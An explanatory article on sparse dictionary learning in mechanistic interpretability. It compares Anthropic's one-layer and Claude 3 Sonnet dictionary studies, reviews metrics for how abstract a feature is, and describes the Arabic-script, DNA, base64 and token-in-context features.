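# From token-in-context features to abstract features: layer, model scale and dictionary size in sparse dictionary learning

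## Sparse dictionaries and the two studies being compared

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret one at a time. A language model computes long lists of numbers for every piece of text it processes. The method rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large fixed set called a dictionary. Researchers try to work out what a feature stands for by collecting the texts on which it is active. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks.

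The AI company Anthropic published two studies of this kind less than eight months apart. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on a very small language model and reported mostly features for particular words and particular kinds of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and reported features that respond to the same concept across languages and in both text and images. Anthropic changed nearly everything else about the experiment along with scale, so the two studies alone cannot show which change explains the different results.

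### Inside a transformer

Both models are transformers. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. It predicts the next token from those before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation as a running sum, known as the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token.

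The stream then passes through a series of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block adds information from the streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the outputs of the block's neurons, which researchers call MLP activations. In the small model of 2023, the nonlinear function is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit, with higher logits for tokens that are more likely to come next.

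A dictionary can be trained on MLP activations or on the residual stream. MLP activations hold what a single block has just computed, while the residual stream at the same depth holds, in fewer dimensions, the original embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

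In a one-layer model, the MLP block is both the first and the last. Only the embedding and one attention layer come before it, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because it makes a feature's effect on the logits almost linear and easy to calculate. They also warned that it might make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

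### Superposition

Many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, which makes individual neurons a poor unit for interpreting a network. One neuron in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that this occurs in small artificial networks once the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

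A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if the directions may deviate slightly from a right angle, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. However, features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with one another. For example, if five features in a plane have directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon and one is active at strength 1, a measurement along a neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, even though that neighbouring feature is absent. A threshold can remove an error of that size when only one feature is active, but the errors add up when several are active, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

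Representing each feature as a single direction is a simplification. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have more complicated geometry, though sparse methods can still recover part of their structure.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features in superposition, the researcher has to recover both the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. Exact recovery is computationally intractable in general, so both studies approximate it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation vector into feature strengths and is trained to rebuild the vector from them. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to classical algorithms partly because it can train on billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model itself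 cannot use.

Write **x** for one activation vector of length *n*, and *m* for the number of features in the dictionary. In the 2023 version the encoder computes the feature strengths

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

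The encoder's matrix $W_e$ has *m* rows and *n* columns, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ is a list of *m* offsets, one per feature. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature *i*, which the ReLU keeps from going below zero. The decoder's matrix $W_d$ has *n* rows and *m* columns, and its *i*-th column, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction of feature *i*. The encoder subtracts the constant vector $\mathbf{b}_d$, and the decoder adds it back.

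Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise an average over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of all active features, so minimizing it pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. A larger λ gives fewer active features per token and a worse reconstruction.

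As written, the loss has a loophole. Training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction untouched and cut the penalty in half. In 2023 the researchers closed it by fixing each $\mathbf{d}_i$ at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied them into the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

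They treat the product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ as the feature's activation. Their encoder also omits the subtraction of $\mathbf{b}_d$.

Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* records other changes to the training recipe. The newer recipe rescales the activations so that a given λ has roughly the same effect in models of different sizes. It also raises λ gradually at the start of training and drops resampling, a 2023 procedure that periodically restarted features that had stopped firing. With large dictionaries, the old recipe had often produced many dead features or many near-copies of one feature, so the jump to millions of features probably depended on the new recipe. Anthropic chose these changes because they lowered the loss, and it left open how else they might affect the features.

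The same note shows that sparsity can vary with the model and the site even when the dictionary size, λ and training length are fixed. Anthropic trained three dictionaries of 131,072 features each, with λ set to 5 and the same training length. On an average token, about 39 features were active for the MLP of a one-layer model, about 70 for an inner MLP of a four-layer model, and about 33 for the four-layer model's residual stream.

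### The two set-ups

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it was the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain, and because training dictionaries for it takes little compute. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, so that others could reproduce the work. They then ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile and trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of the resulting activation vectors. In their main series of dictionaries, A/0 to A/5, the sparsity penalty stays fixed while the size grows from 512 to 131,072 features.

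Most of their analysis concerns A/1, which has 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers set both groups aside, which left 3,636. To check how much of the MLP's effect the dictionary captures, they replaced the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured the model's predictions. A/1 preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and A/5 preserved 94.5%.

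The second study uses the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released in March 2024, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. Templeton and colleagues posted their paper to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. They give three reasons for reading the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than the MLP, so training takes less compute. It also gathers the output of all earlier layers, so a feature spread across several layers may appear there as a single feature. Finally, they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

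That last reason rested in part on informal observations in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, where the middle layers of an eight-layer model seemed to hold the most high-level features. The researchers therefore looked for abstract features where they already expected to find them. Finding them there fits that expectation, but it is weak evidence that the size of the model or of the dictionary caused them to appear.

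They trained three dictionaries on text, without any images or any of the formatted conversations that Anthropic uses to fine-tune its assistants.

| | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer, not fine-tuned | Claude 3 Sonnet, fine-tuned |
| Depth and width | 1 layer; 512 MLP neurons; residual stream of 128 dimensions | Many layers; size undisclosed |
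| Model's training data | The Pile: 100 billion tokens of text | Anthropic's own mixture; the model also handles images |
| Site read | MLP activations | Residual stream |
| Relative position | The only layer, hence first and last | Halfway through |
| Dictionary sizes | 512 to 131,072 features; main analysis on 4,096 | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| Sparsity penalty | On strengths, with directions of length 1 | On strength times length of direction |
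| Active features per token | Varies with λ and dictionary size | Under 300 on average |
| Quality of fit | 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction (A/1) | At least 65% of the variance in activations |
| Dead features | 168 of 4,096 (about 4%), over 100 million tokens | About 2%, 35% and 65% by increasing size, over 10 million tokens |
| Features shown in detail | Those that simple character tests can identify | Mostly those found by searching for a concept |

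The rows on fit and dead features are not directly comparable between the studies. For fit, one study measured the effect on the model's predictions and the other measured the numerical error in the activations. The studies also looked for dead features in samples of different sizes, 100 million tokens and 10 million, so a feature had ten times as many chances to fire in the larger sample.

### Why the pair cannot settle the cause

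The smallest Sonnet dictionary has eight times as many features as the largest one-layer dictionary and 256 times as many as A/1. Comparing dictionary sizes relative to model width would be fairer, since a wider stream can hold more features. A/1 has eight features per neuron, but Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width.

The activation site and layer position also changed together. A one-layer model has no middle layer, and the 2024 study includes no dictionary trained on Sonnet's MLP activations or on its final layer. A model trained only on text cannot have features that respond to pictures, whatever its depth or the size of the dictionary. Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the small model's training tokens, which also limits what the model could learn about meanings shared between languages.

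The way each team chose features to display may have widened the contrast between the two studies. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the features they studied closely. They wanted features whose presence a simple formula could verify, such as one for Arabic script, which favours features tied to particular characters. Templeton and colleagues had far too many features to inspect, so they mainly wrote a prompt about a concept, looked at which features fired most strongly on it, and often discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. They used contrasting prompts because the strongest features on a prompt were often about syntax, punctuation or specific words, so this method filtered out the kind of feature that was prominent in the earlier study.

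Selection probably does not explain the whole difference between the studies. The 2023 team also published every feature for browsing, and it based its remarks on what was common on whole dictionaries. The 2024 team drew random samples of features, but used them to test whether features were easier to interpret than neurons. A fair comparison would need the share of abstract features in a random sample, which neither study reports.

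Templeton and colleagues suggest two causes. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, and they attributed the shallow knowledge visible in the 2023 features to the one-layer model. Both explanations could be right, and the dictionary's size, its training objective or the model's data may also have contributed. Which of these differences produced the change in the reported features, and how much of that change is in the features themselves?

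## Kinds of feature and ways to measure how abstract they are

Measuring how much of the change lies in the features themselves requires a test of abstractness that works the same way on any dictionary. Neither Anthropic study applied one, but their terms for kinds of feature are a good starting point.

A description of a feature can be wrong in two ways, and Bricken and colleagues checked for both. A feature is specific if the thing in the description is usually present when the feature fires. It is sensitive if it usually fires when that thing is present. The definitions here ask for both:

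- A single-token feature fires on one vocabulary item almost wherever it occurs, and on little else.
- A context feature fires on most tokens within one kind of text, such as Arabic script or base64 strings (computer data written out as ordinary characters), and rarely outside it.
- A token-in-context feature fires on a particular token only within one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose.
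- An abstract feature follows a meaning or function across different surface forms, which may be wordings, languages, images or programming languages.

Real features fit these definitions only roughly. The main Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model does not fire on the common prefix "al-", which activates another feature instead. The feature for "the" in mathematics also fires on words like "this" and "special" when a noun phrase is about to follow.

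The definitions also overlap. Single-token, context and token-in-context features differ in which tokens and texts activate them, whereas abstractness depends on what can change in the text without deactivating the feature. A feature that fired equally on physics writing in English and Russian would be both a context feature and an abstract one.

### Three properties behind one word

Researchers use "abstract" for at least three properties, and a feature can have one without the others. Breadth over tokens is the variety of vocabulary items on which a feature fires. Invariance to surface form means that the feature keeps firing when the wording, language or medium changes but the meaning does not. Dependence on multi-step computation is how much processing the model must do on the text to determine whether the feature should be on.

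| Feature for | Breadth over tokens | Invariance to form | Computation needed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | High | Low: transliteration into Latin letters would switch it off | Little: the characters nearly settle it | Context |
| The word "bridge" in several languages | Low: about one word per language | High across languages | Little: each word needs linking to a shared meaning | Abstract |
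| A named landmark | Low for the name alone, higher with descriptions | High only if translations, descriptions or pictures also trigger it | Some: joining the parts of a name, or recalling facts that fit a description | Abstract only if it goes beyond one form of the name |
| A bug in code | High: an error can fall on almost any token | High if it covers different bugs and programming languages | Much: the model has to work out what the code should do | Abstract, unless it detects one particular typo |

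The "bridge" case matters for the comparison between the two Anthropic studies because linking a handful of translations to one direction may take very little depth. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) reports that words with the same meaning are sometimes linked across languages in a model's first layer. A feature for bugs differs because it requires a judgement that takes several rounds of attention. The one-layer model's MLP activations follow only one round, so that judgement cannot appear there, whatever the size of the dictionary.

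### Counting the tokens

The easiest property to measure is breadth. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, use token distribution entropy. They take the text examples on which a feature fires most strongly and add up its activation on each vocabulary item *t*, giving a total $a_t$. Dividing by the grand total turns these into shares, and the measure is the entropy of the shares:

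$$p_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_{t'} a_{t'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has $p = 1$ for that token, so $H = 0$. One that fires equally on 8 tokens has a share of 1/8 for each, so $H = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Equal firing on 30 tokens gives $H = \ln 30 \approx 3.40$ nats.

The formula does not account for what tokens have in common. Suppose one feature fires equally on 30 pieces of Arabic script and another fires equally on 30 words for mistakes, drawn from ten languages. Both score 3.40. A multilingual "bridge" feature that fired equally on eight words would score only 2.08, below the script feature, although the bridge feature is more abstract. Capitalization adds to the problem because "bridge" and "Bridge" are usually separate vocabulary items.

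Heap and colleagues say that the entropy does not directly measure abstractness. In one of their controls, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different embedding every time it occurred. The resulting features had consistently high entropy because they had no stable connection to any word. High entropy can therefore come from a meaning, a script or plain noise. Low entropy is more informative because it shows that a feature's strongest activations fall on very few tokens.

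*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a related score, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. The paper counts a feature as highly token-dependent if it scores above 0.5. A feature whose activation is spread evenly over 60 tokens would score exactly 0.5. Between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" features scored above 0.5, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

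Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, wanted to pick out single-token features specifically. They look at a feature's top 20 activating tokens and compute two numbers:

$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{lexical purity} = \frac{\text{slots held by the most frequent word}}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activation values, and purity ignores capitals and leading spaces. Suppose a feature's highest value is 10.0, on "bridge", and its next highest is 6.5. The gap ratio is (10.0 − 6.5)/10.0 = 0.35. If "bridge" or "Bridge" fills 14 of the 20 slots, purity is 14/20 = 0.70. Cho and colleagues require a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a token that begins a word, so this feature counts as single-token.

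The test is strict. As written, the formula allows $v_2$ to belong to the same word as $v_1$, so a feature that reached 10.0 on "bridge" and 9.8 on "Bridge" would have a gap of 0.02 and fail, even if it fired on nothing else. The rule against word fragments has an even larger effect, cutting the number of single-token features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, from 4,227 to 364. Passing is good evidence that a feature is tied to one word, but a feature can fail without being abstract. The Arabic-script feature and the multilingual "bridge" feature would both fail on purity.

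### Changing the language or the wording

Measuring invariance means changing the form of a text and watching what the feature does. For languages, Harrasse and colleagues give each feature a multilingual score. They run a model on short passages in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and count the passages $A_l$ in each language *l* on which the feature fires at least once. The score is again an entropy, this time over languages and scaled to run from 0 to 1:

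$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}}, \qquad M = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature scores 0 if it fires in only one language, $\ln 2/\ln 5 \approx 0.43$ if it fires equally in two, and 1 if it fires equally in all five. They applied the formula to cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict the outputs of MLP blocks, but it works for any dictionary.

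The passages are not translations of one another, so a high score shows only that a feature is active in many languages. A feature for digits, for example, could score close to 1. The score also depends on which languages are sampled. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, so it would look more multilingual in a sample that included them.

Using translations of the same text fixes part of this. Let *A* be the set of features active on a sentence and *B* the set active on its translation. Their overlap, known as the Jaccard index or intersection-over-union, is

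$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each sentence activates 15 features and they share 8, there are 22 different features and $J = 8/22 \approx 0.36$. That number means little without a comparison, because two unrelated sentences also share features, such as those for punctuation. Overlaps are also hard to compare between texts of different lengths. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared the features active on translations of the same text. Jermyn and Gurnee revisited those results in *Features & In-context learning* and found that the overlap grew with the length of the sample. One explanation they raise is that spurious activations dominate the score.

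Wording needs its own tests, because a feature can respond to particular words rather than to their meaning. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of backtracking, where a reasoner drops one plan for another. A writer can backtrack without using the word "wait", and a sign asking visitors to wait by the entrance uses the word without any backtracking. A feature that responds only to the word would miss the first case and activate wrongly on the second. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) uses an existing pair of tests for these two errors.

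In the token-injection test, they insert a feature's favourite words into unrelated passages and see how far its activation rises. They express the rise in standard deviations, calling a feature token-driven at 0.8 or more and context-dependent below 0.2. In the paraphrase test, they reword passages on which the feature fires, and separately shuffle the original tokens. With *z* for the feature's activation, the share that survives rewording is

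$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

where the baseline comes from an unrelated prompt. The feature's score is the median of this share minus the median of the same share for shuffled text. If a feature typically keeps 70% of its activation under rewording and 40% under shuffling, it scores 0.3. A negative score means that it follows the words more closely than the meaning.

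### How much context a feature reads

Multi-step computation is the hardest of the three properties to measure. Lin and colleagues offer a partial substitute, feature nonlocality, which captures how far a feature's activation depends on earlier parts of the text. They take a position *T* where the feature fires with strength $f_T$ and calculate how sensitive that strength is to a small change in the embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$ of each token up to and including *T*:

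$$q_t = \frac{\|\partial f_T/\partial \mathbf{e}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_{t' \le T}\|\partial f_T/\partial \mathbf{e}_{t'}\|_2^2}, \qquad N = -\sum_{t \le T} q_t \log_2 q_t$$

The score is in bits, averaged over the feature's strongest activations. A feature that depends on one position scores 0, and one that depends equally on 32 positions scores 5. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a feature for the name "Robert" scores near the bottom of the scale, and one for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.0.

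Nonlocality distinguishes features that might be given the same label. Lin and colleagues imagine two features labelled "beauty", one that fires on the word and another that fires on a scene the text has described as beautiful. Only the second depends on a stretch of context.

Nonlocality is moderately correlated with invariance. Among about 100 candidate reasoning features, those with higher nonlocality tended to respond less to injected words (rank correlations of −0.39 to −0.46) and held up slightly better under paraphrase (0.27). High nonlocality also doesn't require several steps of computation. A feature that averaged evidence about the topic over 100 tokens could score highly after one round of attention.

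### Asking a judge

A judge can consider things that formulas miss. Wang and colleagues draw 1,000 features at random from a dictionary. For each feature, a blinded judge reads ten texts, each from a different document, on which the feature fires strongly. The feature counts as high-level if at least six of the ten texts share a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, is enough to explain them. All 1,000 features stay in the denominator, so the result estimates the share of the dictionary that is high-level (17.2% for one ordinary token-level dictionary). Neither Anthropic study reports such a figure.

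The Arabic-script feature should fail this rubric because a surface rule covers it, while a feature for bugs should pass. The rubric is weak because it relies on strong activations. Bricken and colleagues found that many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their top examples, but not when weaker activations are included. They therefore sampled evenly from the whole activation range for their own blinded ratings of interpretability. A feature could likewise look abstract when it activates strongly but follow particular words when it activates weakly, or the reverse.

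### Why automated interpretability scores do not help

Both Anthropic studies also had language models describe features and then scored the descriptions. In the 2023 study, Claude wrote an explanation of a feature from examples and used it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Heap and colleagues use a method that takes less compute, which marks certain tokens in a text and asks a model whether the marks fit the description.

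Both methods give higher scores to features that are easy to predict from a short description, and a feature that fires only on the word "papers" is among the easiest. Cho and colleagues found that the automatic descriptions of 64% of single-token features contained the token, compared with 8% for other features. Abstract features can also score well, but if anything the scores favour less abstract ones, because the describer has to infer an abstract feature's concept from a few examples and the scorer has to recognise new instances of it.

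Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance, then trained dictionaries on the activations of the randomized networks. In the largest model, the features of the random network scored about as well as those of the trained one. Many fired on a single word, such as "small", "tasks" or "Stark". Within the random networks, features with higher token entropy tended to have lower scores. The trained network also had features with both high entropy and high scores, which are better candidates for abstraction, but they don't show up in an average over the whole dictionary.

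The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models. This fits the 2023 study, in which a dictionary trained on a one-layer model with shuffled weights contained many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

### Do labels hold across languages and scripts?

Even a good score shows only that a label fits the kind of text it came from. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels on other text using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script to the other without loss, which changes the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning fixed.

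Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Karne paired each one with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length, giving 3,600 texts. The main model was Google's Gemma-3-27B, with a public dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer. Karne recorded which features were active on the last token of each text.

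The overlap between sets of active features, averaged over layers, was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. When script, language and wording all changed, from an English sentence to a Russian paraphrase, the overlap was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. So a good part of the active features stay the same even when the form of a sentence changes completely.

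To test the labels, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, with labels that described content, such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions". The miss rate is the share of cases where such a feature fails to fire on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
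|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. Part of that gap comes from selecting only features that had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so Karne treats its size as an upper limit. The selection does not favour either Serbian script, though, and at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. At layer 16 there was no clear difference. The labels were mostly accurate for the examples used to produce them, but readers could not have predicted the misses from their wording.

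Karne suspects that the training data explains the differences in miss rates. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for under 0.3%. Serbian is also written more often in Latin letters. The miss rates follow that order, but the study did not vary the training data, and it covers only three languages, two of them closely related. A broader feature may also activate where a narrow one fails, in which case the model still represents the meaning.

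A feature's invariance is a matter of degree, and researchers can claim it only for the forms of input they have tested. A few examples in several languages can show that a feature is multilingual, but not how often it fails to activate on the same content in those languages.

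## What the one-layer dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues studied four features in depth, one each for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew script. They learned about the rest of their dictionaries by browsing features, rating a sample and using automated scoring. The evidence about what the four features do is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how common each kind of feature is.

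### The Arabic-script feature

To check what the feature responds to, the researchers needed a separate way to tell whether a token belongs to Arabic text. They built a proxy, a score that a short program can compute without looking at the model. For a string *s*, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The left side compares how likely the string is in Arabic text with how likely it is in the training data as a whole. The right side follows from Bayes' rule and is easier to compute, because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character is Arabic and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of training tokens, so the score is about $\ln(1/0.0013) \approx 6.6$ for an all-Arabic string and about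 −16.4 for any other string. Each token takes the highest score of any string that ends with it.

Although Arabic is rare in the data, it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, more than 600 times its overall share. It makes up 25% of the tokens with the weakest activations and 98% of those with activations above 5.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the weak activations on other text. The proxy misses spaces and punctuation inside Arabic passages, because other scripts share those characters. Weak activations may reflect uncertainty in the model itself. The dictionary may be too small to include every feature in the model, and the missing ones could show up as weak activations of others. Weak activations also matter less than strong ones, because a feature's effect on this model's logits is nearly proportional to how strongly it activates.

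The feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy across 40 million tokens. Much of the shortfall comes from Arabic tokens that other features cover. One of those features fires on the prefix "al-". The tokenizer also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the main feature usually fires only on the second, so another feature covers the first.

A feature that tracks Arabic text this closely could still be irrelevant to the model's behaviour, since a dictionary can pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. The autoencoder trains only on the MLP's activations, not on what the model does with them, so the feature's effect on the output is an independent check. The researchers measured this effect in three ways.

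They first calculated how much the feature raises or lowers the logit of each vocabulary item. The effect is close to zero for most items, but a small separate group, made up of Arabic characters and pieces of them, gets a large boost. Next, they ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution from the MLP activations throughout a passage and running the rest of the model on the result. In one short passage, this made every Arabic-script token harder to predict and the full stop easier. Finally, they pinned the feature at its highest observed value while the model generated text. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, the model would normally continue the list, but with the feature pinned it produced Arabic script.

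No single neuron corresponds to the Arabic feature. Among the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron, Arabic appears for only one neuron, and in only one of its texts. The feature's direction involves at least 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The researchers tested the other three features in similar ways. They also trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random starting point, made a dictionary for it, and looked for a counterpart to each feature.

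| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with counterpart in second model | A source of disagreement with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover "al-" and the first parts of split characters |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | The proxy misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers the first parts of split characters |

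The DNA proxy treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. It only covers groups of at least two tokens, because a token like "CAT" also appears in ordinary text. In the examples inspected, when the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, it fired on "TGG AGT", which the proxy rejects because of the space. It also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where 5' denotes one end of a DNA strand. Ablating the feature there made the sequence that followed harder to predict. The feature therefore responds to signs that a DNA sequence will follow, as well as to the letters.

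The low figure for base64 is mostly due to a poor proxy. Base64 uses upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two symbols, and the proxy gives high scores to strings that resemble random draws from those 64 characters. Hexadecimal strings, which are numbers written in base 16, also score highly because they contain only digits and the letters A to F, all of which are allowed in base64, and look nothing like ordinary prose. The dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature stays off on those strings. It also stays off on single digits within base64, which another feature covers.

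Bricken and colleagues class the DNA and base64 features as context features, and the Arabic and Hebrew script features fit the same definition. These four are the best-documented features in the study, and readers can easily mistake them for examples of its best-known finding, token-in-context features.

The researchers picked these cases because simple proxies were easy to define. They note that this would be hard for most of the features they found, such as one for text about fantasy games. That is still a context feature, but no list of permitted characters describes it. The four showcased features make the dictionary look more like a set of character detectors than it was.

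The showcased features also matched more closely between the two models than features usually did. The typical feature in A/1 had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. The contents of A/1 are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both models had the same design and training data, so the match cannot show whether a deeper model would have similar features.

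### "The" in mathematics and a hundred other places

The large number of token-in-context features surprised the researchers. In A/0, the smallest dictionary of the main series, one feature fires mainly on "the" in mathematical prose and another on the "<" that opens an HTML tag. In A/4, the second largest, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts. The researchers saw similar families of features for "a", "of" and punctuation such as full stops.

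Some features of this type are easy to justify. "Die" is an article in German and a verb in English, so it makes sense for a model to treat the two separately. Separate features for "the" in mathematics and in physics are stranger, because the word means the same thing in both.

The text that follows a token differs by context. In a one-layer model, no later layers sit between the features and the output, so every feature also acts as a prediction of the next token. The feature for "the" in mathematics raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter". This is why it also fires on "this" and "special". A description based only on the tokens where the feature fires would make those cases look like errors.

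One feature can lead to another activating through the text that the model writes. In A/0, one feature fires on words in capitals and another on underscores. Each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other, so they can produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Bricken and colleagues compare such groups of features to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. They also found groups that generate HTML and chat transcripts.

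### Why an MLP layer would combine tokens with contexts

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives a theoretical reason to expect these features. An attention head is mostly limited to linking two inputs to one output, for example by using an earlier token and the current one to predict the next. An MLP layer is better suited to detecting conjunctions of many tokens. Recognizing "the" in mathematical prose requires such a conjunction, which combines the current token with enough earlier tokens to identify the text as mathematics.

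A neuron can respond to a combination of two inputs without responding to either one alone. Suppose that the word "the" adds 1 to a neuron's input, that evidence of a mathematical context, gathered by attention, adds another 1, and that the neuron has a fixed offset of −1.5. If only one is present, the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU turns it into zero, but if both are present, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron fires. Real features spread over many neurons, but the same thresholding lets the layer as a whole respond in this way.

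Such conjunctions can also improve predictions. Suppose the model instead had separate features for "the" and for mathematics, each adding a fixed amount to the logits. If the mathematics feature added 3 to the logit of "denominator", it would do so after every word in a mathematical text, including words that a noun cannot follow. A single feature for "the" in mathematical text can limit this increase to positions after "the".

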